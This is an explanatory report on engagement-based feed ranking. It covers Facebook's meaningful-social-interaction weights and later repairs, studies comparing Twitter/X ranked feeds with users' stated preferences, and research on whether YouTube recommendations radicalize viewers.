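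Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in a November 2018 analysis, Facebook's researchers found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and websites. This doesn't prove that negative comments cause clicks, because a shocking story can attract both.

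Other researchers who studied how posts spread wrote that misinformation, toxicity, and violent content "are inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

A Facebook employee had asked early on whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the weight on reactions promoted far more loved posts than hated ones. That is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but it doesn't answer the data scientists' finding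 about the posts that angry reactions promoted.

### How parties and publishers adapted

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried not to use them, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

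A ranking system can make a feed more negative by favoring the negative posts that already exist or by leading authors to write more of them. Suppose a party publishes ten posts a month, five of them attacks, and the ranking gives each attack four times as many views as a positive post. Attacks then get 20 of every 25 views, or 80%, even though the party hasn't changed what it writes. If the party notices and switches to eight attacks and two positive posts, attacks get 32 of every 34 views, or 94%.

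This difference affects how quickly a change to the ranking could fix the problem. If Facebook then treated every post equally, 80% of the views would still go to attacks until the party posted fewer of them. A user with a chronological feed would see the same 80%. The experiments that changed some users' feeds during the 2020 US election therefore could not remove the effects of two and a half years of adaptation.

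The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own output, and parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their negativity. In Spain, the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes themselves could explain much of the increase.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) is a broader, independent study. It sampled the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and used a language model to classify about 187 million posts from 2012 to 2023 as political or not. It then used a statistical model to project the trend from before January 2018 forward. The actual share of political posts was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth.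 These are relative increases. If 18% of the posts on someone's followed pages were political, which is the average over the whole period, a 15.5% rise would bring the share to about 21%.

The number of political posts hardly changed, so their share must have risen because there were fewer posts about everything else. In the first year, the total number of posts was roughly 13% lower than predicted. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that got little engagement, but their data consists of posts that pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed them to anyone. A more natural reading is that non-political pages reached fewer people and published less, which would be another form of adaptation. The study has no comparison group unaffected by the change, and the later figure covers four years that include the pandemic and the 2020 presidential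 election, so that figure is less reliable than the first.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that the 2018 weights may also have driven left-wing and right-wing audiences further apart in the news they engaged with, but its evidence is correlational.

### Repairs and a refusal

Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps. In December 2019 it still counted the same as other reactions. By September 2020 it was worth 1.5 points, and staff announced that month that it would soon be worth zero. They had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which of the two would be "more externally defendable". After the change to zero, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

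In the example above, this fix would cut the attack on the politician from 420 points to 320. The attack would still rank above the holiday photo, because most of its points come from comments. Facebook planned to filter out deleted and single-character comments at the same time, but that would not remove a five-word insult.

Facebook also demoted posts it considered harmful by cutting their scores by 50% to 90%. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that an average post scored a few hundred points, but there was no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Cutting a billion points by 90% leaves 100 million, which is enough to stay at the top of anyone's feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

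A third repair concerned "downstream MSI". When Facebook scored a post for a user, it added points for the comments and shares that other people were likely to make if the post was passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment and a 2% chance of resharing the post, and a reshare would lead to ten significant comments from others. If the formula simply added the points, with 30 for each significant comment, the user's own comment would contribute 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points and the comments down the chain would contribute 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points. The post would appear high on this user's screen mostly because of how other people might react to it.

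Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Facebook staff proposed removing downstream MSI for all posts in countries the company called "at-risk", because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under this rule, Facebook wouldn't repair MSI if doing so materially lowered MSI. Reducing downstream MSI means showing fewer of the posts that set off long chains of comments and shares, so an effective repair was likely to result in some lost interactions. Setting the angry reaction's weight to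 zero was easier to accept because activity didn't fall.

### Facebook's replies and the limits of the memos

Facebook disputed the importance of the change more than the contents of the documents. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking, and that Facebook had run three tests before the launch. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a Facebook team worked to prevent this.

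The leaked documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff knew and decided. They contain the point values, warnings, proposals and reasons for rejecting some of those proposals. They are weaker evidence of how MSI affected the public. The archive that Harvard opened in 2023 holds more than 800 documents, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), but it is only a selection of the company's records. Many of the employees who wrote the documents worked on teams whose job was to look for harm. Reporters have mostly published the documents' conclusions without the data or methods needed to check them.

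The documents also contain little evidence about how the ranking affected people's beliefs. In a comment on the report about European parties, one employee wrote that they had seen their mother become polarized, but that doesn't show what she would have thought with a different feed. Stone, however, was replying to a stronger claim than the researchers made. They argued that the ranking rewarded outrage, which could be true even if Facebook had no measurable effect on national polarization.

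### Political posts and the feed in 2025 and 2026

Facebook eventually went further on political posts than Zuckerberg had been willing to go in 2020. Stepanov was one of the two managers who announced the tests: Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, wrote that users didn't want politics to take over their feeds. Over the next 18 months the company reduced the weight of predicted comments and shares on political posts, first in tests and then worldwide in July 2022. In 2023 it gave more weight to surveys that asked people which posts were informative or worth their time. By its own count, politics made up less than 3% of what people saw. (The 18% in Zaman and colleagues' study is a share of the posts that followed pages and groups published, which is a different measure.)

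*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organizations. Reactions to the posts fell over those years, and reactions to low-quality and high-quality sources became more similar. That convergence stopped after January 2025, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended the policy. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, commits the company to treating political posts more like any others and allows it to recommend them from accounts people don't follow. Users can choose to see less politics. The document gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell whether comments and shares again count for as much on political posts as they do elsewhere.

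The general ranking now uses many more predictions than the 2018 point system did. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the ranking stage scores about 500 posts from friends, groups and followed pages. Among other things, it predicts whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the linked site.

A longer, undated list from Meta includes the chance that a user will find a post "worth your time". A predicted angry reaction, which once counted five times as much as a like, now lowers a post's position. But the list also includes the number of further comments a post will get if the user comments on or shares it, which is close to the idea behind downstream MSI.

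The feed has also moved away from the friends and family that Zuckerberg wanted to favor in 2018. In the second quarter of 2026, 36.6% of US feed views were of recommended posts from sources people had no connection to, 20.2% were of friends' posts, and 14.6% were of posts from groups, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). When Meta demoted copied videos to help original ones, it reported the result as a doubling of views and time spent watching, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*.

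## Does engagement ranking show people what they say they want?

In a test on Twitter in February 2023, users rated the tweets that engagement ranking chose for them slightly higher than the newest tweets from accounts they followed, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower. Similarly, users surveyed by Facebook in 2018 thought their feeds were getting worse while interactions improved. How much this counts against engagement ranking depends on whether people's behavior or their survey answers are the better guide to what they want.

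### The case for trusting behavior

Economists usually trust revealed preferences more than stated ones. Someone who says in a survey that they want long articles about tax policy loses nothing by never reading one. Milli and colleagues mention the standard doubts that survey answers may not predict behavior and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

People's behavior favors the ranked feed. In randomized experiments at Twitter, users spent more time on the platform with it than with the chronological feed, even though they could switch to the chronological one. If such choices show what people want, a company that ignored them would be deciding for adults what is good for them.

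The objection is that people often act on impulse and wish they hadn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gave the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take it away. A host who refills the bowl has misread the guest's behavior, though refilling it might have been right if the bowl had contained salad.

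### A model in which longer sessions can mean less value

Kleinberg and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically. They assumed that the platform wants to benefit its users, so any failure in the model comes from misreading their behavior, not from greed.

The model treats each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and system 2 is thoughtful, and only system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

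- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which makes the user go straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

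A session has two phases. System 2 is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. It then wants to leave, but the user carries on for as long as system 1 keeps responding, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

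Suppose that v is 1.3 and W is 1. The table compares two ways of making the same feed more engaging.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |

Both changes add three items to the average session. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart, although one benefits the user and the other wipes out everything the user gained.

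If p rises above 0.75, the net value becomes negative. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so the user stops opening it, and the average session falls from 13 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. They also proved that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

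Moreishness is not always harmful. If gripping items are also more valuable to system 2, engagement and value both rise with moreishness up to a point. After that, sessions keep getting longer while value falls.

Engagement and value can diverge in the model, but the model can't be used to estimate how often they do on a real platform. It also assumes that system 2, the user's thoughtful self, is always right, which is debatable. Someone who spends an unplanned evening watching comedy clips may be glad they did. In the model, return visits are a better sign of value than time spent, because system 2 decides whether to return, but a return visit only shows that the user expects it to be worth more than nothing.

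### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues showed each of the 806 Twitter users in their audit ten tweets from the user's ranked timeline and ten from the user's chronological timeline, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it, and the user could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no". Some users took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of timelines.

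| | Chronological | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

On average, users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 SD higher overall and the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Both differences are statistically significant, though neither is large.

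The study's 26 planned outcomes do not include a separate rating for non-political tweets, but it can be estimated from the table. If a quarter of each timeline was political, which roughly fits the study's other figures, users wanted about 64% of the non-political tweets in the chronological timeline and 68% of those in the ranked one. Engagement ranking therefore seems to have matched what users wanted slightly better than the chronological timeline did for non-political tweets, but worse for political ones.

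The ranked tweets were also more hostile than the chronological ones. Anger was 0.47 SD higher, and partisanship and out-group animosity (hostility towards the other political side) were each 0.24 SD higher. Percentages are easier to interpret, because these SDs measure the spread between users' average timelines, which is narrower than the spread between single tweets. Readers saw at least slight anger in 26% of ranked tweets and 18% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52% for anger, and 44% and 37% for out-group animosity. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets in place of the readers.

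Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.27 SD), but also happier (by 0.12 SD). The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, because they assumed that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers also felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). They answered about one tweet at a time, so the study doesn't show whether the feelings lasted or changed anyone's opinions.

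The comparison has some weaknesses. A chronological feed favors accounts that post constantly (in this study, most often Reuters and the New York Times), so it is not a neutral sample of what people want. The ranked timelines contained 1,387 tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, or about 8% of the total, compared with 151 in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the feeds came from that boost rather than from predicted engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

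### Ranking the same tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. They also tried a version that broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group animosity. The table shows how each timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties settled against animosity |
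|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking tweets by people's answers removed most of the extra anger, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and animosity came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. Readers' feelings about the two sides also did not differ significantly between the two timelines. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make their feed more agreeable without improving their view of their opponents.

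The tie-breaking version did better. It chose only between tweets that a user had rated equally, so it reduced hostility without sacrificing the user's stated preferences. It also did not increase the share of tweets from the user's own side. Both versions were simulations with a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome, but this study couldn't test that.

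### Replies to posts that people object to

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their ratings of single posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the person's "Following" feed and from "For You", the feed that X ranks by predicted engagement. The researchers used a language model to classify which values each post expressed.

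The researchers ranked values by how much they increased a post's chance of appearing in "For You" when it came from a followed account. They compared this ranking with the user's own ranking of values using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Posts from the accounts users followed matched users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats. This fits an earlier study by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking doubled the right-leaning share of the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%, while the left-leaning share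 that right-leaning users saw stayed at 21%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to argue with a post. The ranking model then predicts that they will reply to similar posts and shows them more of these.

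Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user makes 7 replies for every 93 likes, and the model's predictions match those frequencies, replies contribute 7 × 27 = 189 to the scores and likes contribute 93. Replies therefore account for two-thirds of their combined total.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on personal behavior cover 961 interactions by 149 people over 24 hours, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues write that their findings are consistent with the loop and that future work must test it causally.

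The mismatch could also have a simpler explanation. X amplified posts that expressed tradition, rule-following and security, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If the amplified posts are popular across the platform and X promotes them to everyone, users who put caring first will get a mismatched feed even if they never reply. The study gives this some support, since the values in the posts with the most engagement overall were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

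Stanford's article about the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim is broader than the paper's result, because likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, mostly went to posts that matched people's values.

These results describe the feed in autumn 2024, and only a new audit could show how well the current one fits users' values.

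### Toxic posts, hostile politicians and low-quality news

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of participants for six weeks. These participants spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the others. A company that ranks posts by time spent therefore has a reason to keep toxic ones in the feed.

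The drop in time doesn't show that people missed the posts, because session length would fall whether the extension had removed what Kleinberg and colleagues call chips or what they call salad. Finding out which it removed requires separately measuring what people thought of the experience. In a test of a feed that showed people fewer toxic posts, users enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to Northwestern University (2026).

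Engagement can also misrepresent what people want because the most active users aren't typical. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively. But when the researchers asked 856 people about such tweets, the public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. This can happen even when nobody acts against their own wishes, because if a few committed partisans do most of the liking, the number of likes mainly reflects their taste. That is a problem for a ranking system that uses everyone's behavior to decide what to show people who rarely click.

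News shows a similar gap between engagement and quality. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analyzed more than 10 million posts on X, BlueSky, TruthSocial, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers compared each user's posts with that user's other posts, because people who share unreliable news might have more followers. A user's links to lower-quality news sites got more engagement than their links to higher-quality ones, even on left-leaning platforms.

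Mastodon's main feed is chronological, so if the pattern holds there too, ranking can't be its only cause. Readers' reactions probably produce some of it, and a ranking system trained on those reactions would amplify it. The study measured source quality, not whether readers wanted the post. Someone may sincerely ask for more articles from an unreliable site, and a feed based on stated preference would supply them.

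### Are surveys any better?

Like engagement, survey answers are a proxy for what people want. Milli and colleagues' participants rated about twenty tweets in half an hour for $10, which is unlike ordinary scrolling, and some may have answered carelessly by the end. The values questionnaire is even further from a real choice, because a person can rank caring above everything else and still open the app to follow a political fight.

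Wanting to look good also doesn't seem to explain the participants' answers in Milli and colleagues' study. They rejected hostile tweets about their own side but kept those about the other side, whereas someone trying to appear fair-minded would have rejected both. The random order also made it hard to favor one feed on purpose.

Better evidence comes from using surveys to predict an outcome that neither the survey nor the ranking model measured directly, such as retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. If survey answers were mostly noise or politeness, giving them more weight in ranking would lower retention or at best leave it unchanged. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. Retention is itself behavior, so here stated preference predicted a slower kind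 of revealed preference better than clicks alone did. But the experts reported a consensus without publishing the data behind it, and retention also serves the platforms' own interests.

Surveys could also be gamed if they became the main ranking target. A platform would have to rank by predicted answers, as YouTube does, and users could learn to write posts that score well on the predictions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let people choose which values their feed should favor. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. But Epstein, who helped build a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, told Stanford that the approach could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes.

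## Do recommendations lead viewers to extreme or one-sided content?

YouTube's recommendations favor a partisan viewer's own side, and accounts that follow them regardless of content sometimes reach far-right or conspiracy channels. But most people who watch such channels seem to have already been looking for them. Researchers have found little evidence that the recommender makes typical viewers' choices steadily more extreme, though they can't rule out effects on small groups or over many years.

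The debate gained wide attention in 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to recommendations for white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Her claim combines several effects, and each needs different evidence.

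### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and radicalization pathways

| Term | Meaning | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Personalization narrows what a platform shows a user | Accounts that differ only in their viewing history get different recommendations, each narrower than a list without personalization |
| Echo chamber | A person's own contacts mostly repeat opinions the person already holds | Most posts from the accounts someone follows agree with that person, even in a chronological feed |
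| Radicalization pathway | A sequence of recommendations leads a viewer from moderate to more extreme content | The same viewers get increasingly extreme recommendations, click on them, and watch things they would not otherwise have found |

*“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* distinguishes echo chambers, which people's contacts create, from filter bubbles, which algorithms create. People also choose content that fits their views, which researchers call selective exposure. Any of the three could explain a record of someone watching only conservative videos.

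A filter bubble can stay the same for years, whereas a pathway (often called a "rabbit hole") by definition leads to more extreme content. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the two separately in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Even confirming that people watched increasingly extreme content would not show what they came to believe.

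*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated users whose choices influenced the software's next recommendations. Each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested. Real users can also search, follow links or close the app, so settling the question requires data from real platforms.

### Commenters who moved to the far right

The best-known evidence for a pathway comes from comments. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. They sorted 349 channels into four groups:

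- the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcast hosts such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan who discuss controversial subjects
- the "alt-lite", right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but flirt with some of the same ideas
- the "alt-right", which promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate
- established media, for comparison.

The researchers then followed the same commenters from year to year. Of the people who had commented only on the first two groups in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an alt-right video. The figure was about 5% for people who had commented only on established media. Roughly 40% of the alt-right's commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the two milder groups.

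Only five of the 900 randomly chosen comments the researchers read criticized the video, so mistaking critics for supporters is probably a minor problem. A bigger problem is that alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos before 2016, compared with nearly 40% for the alt-lite. Someone who already held alt-right views in 2013 had few such videos to comment on, and would look like a convert when more appeared later.

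The study gives much weaker evidence that recommendations caused the movement. Between May and July 2019, the researchers recorded YouTube's recommendations without logging in, and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following suggested channels, and about once in 2,000 by following suggested videos. The rate for videos was this low even though the simulation ignored suggestions that led outside the channels in the study, which were more than 75% of the total. The researchers wrote that their work offered little insight into why people moved, and that personalized recommendations might look completely different.

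### Automated viewers with political tastes

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested personalized recommendations using 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers recorded the videos YouTube then showed on each account's homepage, and afterward had the account start from one video and follow 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

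To place a video politically, they looked at people who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known partisan figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of right-wing figures and L is the number of left-wing ones. If R is 30 and L is 10, the video's slant is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1.

The homepages fit the definition of a filter bubble, but they also included videos from the opposing side. The first video matched the account's own category 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Among the eight videos visible without scrolling, these shares fell to 33.6% and 48.0%. About 23% of the videos on very-left homepages came from the right, and about 14% of those on very-right homepages came from the left.

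The evidence that recommendations gradually lead viewers to more extreme content was weaker. After 20 steps, very-right accounts were getting 37% more very-right videos than at the start, but very-left accounts saw no similar growth. The videos that matched an account's leaning hardly became more extreme, with their average slant moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, the 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, had described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". In the published version, the researchers reported no meaningful increase in extremity.

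The share of recommendations from channels the researchers called problematic did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, before declining again. On average, 36.1% of accounts were shown at least one such recommendation. This figure is much higher than the share at any single step because small chances add up over many steps. An account with a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would have a 33% chance of seeing at least one.

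"Problematic" is a broad label here. The list of 4,150 channels covers QAnon and white identitarians, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so Joe Rogan's podcast counts as problematic. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature, finding that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". The automated accounts accepted every "up next" video, so their results don't show whether people take those pathways.

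### Viewers who were already looking

Early evidence against the radicalization theory came from Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019). They mapped recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favored mainstream and politically neutral channels over radical ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). Their study, like the 2019 comment study, used accounts with no viewing history. Haroon and colleagues read it less favorably, noting that 16% of the paths it mapped led from moderate to extreme channels, which can be true even if YouTube sends most traffic to mainstream ones.

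Researchers can use browsing histories to see how people reach radical videos. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), a study led by Homa Hosseinmardi, analyzed the histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News of any kind made up 11% of their YouTube viewing, and most of it came from mainstream sources. On average, people did not watch more radical content as a session went on or as the months passed. Those who did watch it also tended to visit websites with similar content. However, "anti-woke" channels gained both viewers and watch time.

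Browsing histories also show that about 40% of views of extreme videos came from recommendations (8.5% from the homepage and 31.8% from video recommendations), according to Haroon and colleagues' summary of the study. But a person who watches a channel every day will see it recommended every day, so these recommendations may not have introduced anyone to the channels they watched. The histories don't include recommendations that people ignored.

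For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension in 2020 to record both what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans and what they watched. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated in a small group who had already expressed high resentment about gender and race. These viewers typically subscribed to the channels and often arrived through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't subscribe to them. In an earlier report on 915 of the participants, 9.2% had watched a video from an extremist channel, but such videos made up under 1% of the recommendations that participants followed.

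When resentful viewers watched extremist videos, YouTube recommended more of these videos to them. The recommender may therefore have sustained an existing interest, even if it seldom created one. The study can't show where the resentment came from, and some viewers may have developed it from watching YouTube years earlier.

### Bots that copy a real person

Neither kind of study answers the causal question, which is what a particular viewer would have watched if the recommender had been in charge. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to find out:

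1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing history.
2. Four bots, each with its own YouTube account, watched the first 60 videos in order. They spent longer on videos that the person had watched for longer. YouTube now had the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, carried on with the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three picked their next 60 videos by a fixed rule. One always took the top "up next" video, another picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
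5. The researchers scored every video by how partisan its channel was, and compared the control with each of the other bots.

The comparison is a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the person's choices − partisanship of the recommender's choices

A score of 0 is neutral, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Suppose the last 60 videos average 0.12 for a person and 0.05 for the "up next" bot. The difference is 0.07, so the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have. A negative difference would mean the recommender was pushing the person towards the extreme.

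The researchers ran this up to three times for each of 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched various amounts of far-right news. For centrists, it made little difference whether the viewer or the recommender chose. For the others, the recommender's choices were less partisan than the viewers' own, and the gap grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. For the "up next" bot, each extra far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003, so 30 more would widen it by about 0.09, slightly more than the standard deviation (SD) of 0.08 across all the scores. The researchers found similar results for far-left viewers.

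This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' finding, because YouTube can recommend mostly right-wing videos to a far-right viewer and still recommend fewer of them than the viewer would choose.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same speed, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

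Calling this gap "preference" slightly overstates the result, however, because the control bot copies a person who was using YouTube with recommendations on the screen. If that person picked the most partisan of ten suggestions every time, the method would attribute the whole gap to the person, although YouTube supplied the list. The experiment therefore tests whether the recommender pulls a passive viewer towards extreme content, but not whether it helps an eager viewer find it.

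The bot study covers only desktop viewing, and its bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes.

### What happens to opinions?

Researchers can't use bots to measure whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. The first was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage.

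In the first three, participants answered a survey and came back a week later to watch videos. The first video was assigned and took a liberal or conservative position. People with clear views got a video from their own side, while moderates got one from a side chosen at random. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For the other half, three agreed and one disagreed.

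The slanted recommendations raised liberal videos' share of what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered their share of what conservatives watched by 12. The effect on viewing time depended on the first video. In one experiment, slanted recommendations kept moderates who started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they reduced the time spent by moderates who started with a conservative video by 4.9 minutes.

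Viewers' opinions hardly changed. The researchers measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and designed the experiments to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The other effects on opinions about the issues were indistinguishable from zero, as were the effects on trust in the media and on affective polarization (the gap in warmth towards the two political sides).

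The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase made no detectable difference. However, moderates who saw a conservative sequence ended up with somewhat different opinions from those who saw a liberal one, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

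Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable studies in the journal *PNAS*. The median exposure was 101 seconds, yet many of those studies found strong effects. If slanted recommendations quickly changed most people's minds about guns or wages, these longer experiments should have detected the effect.

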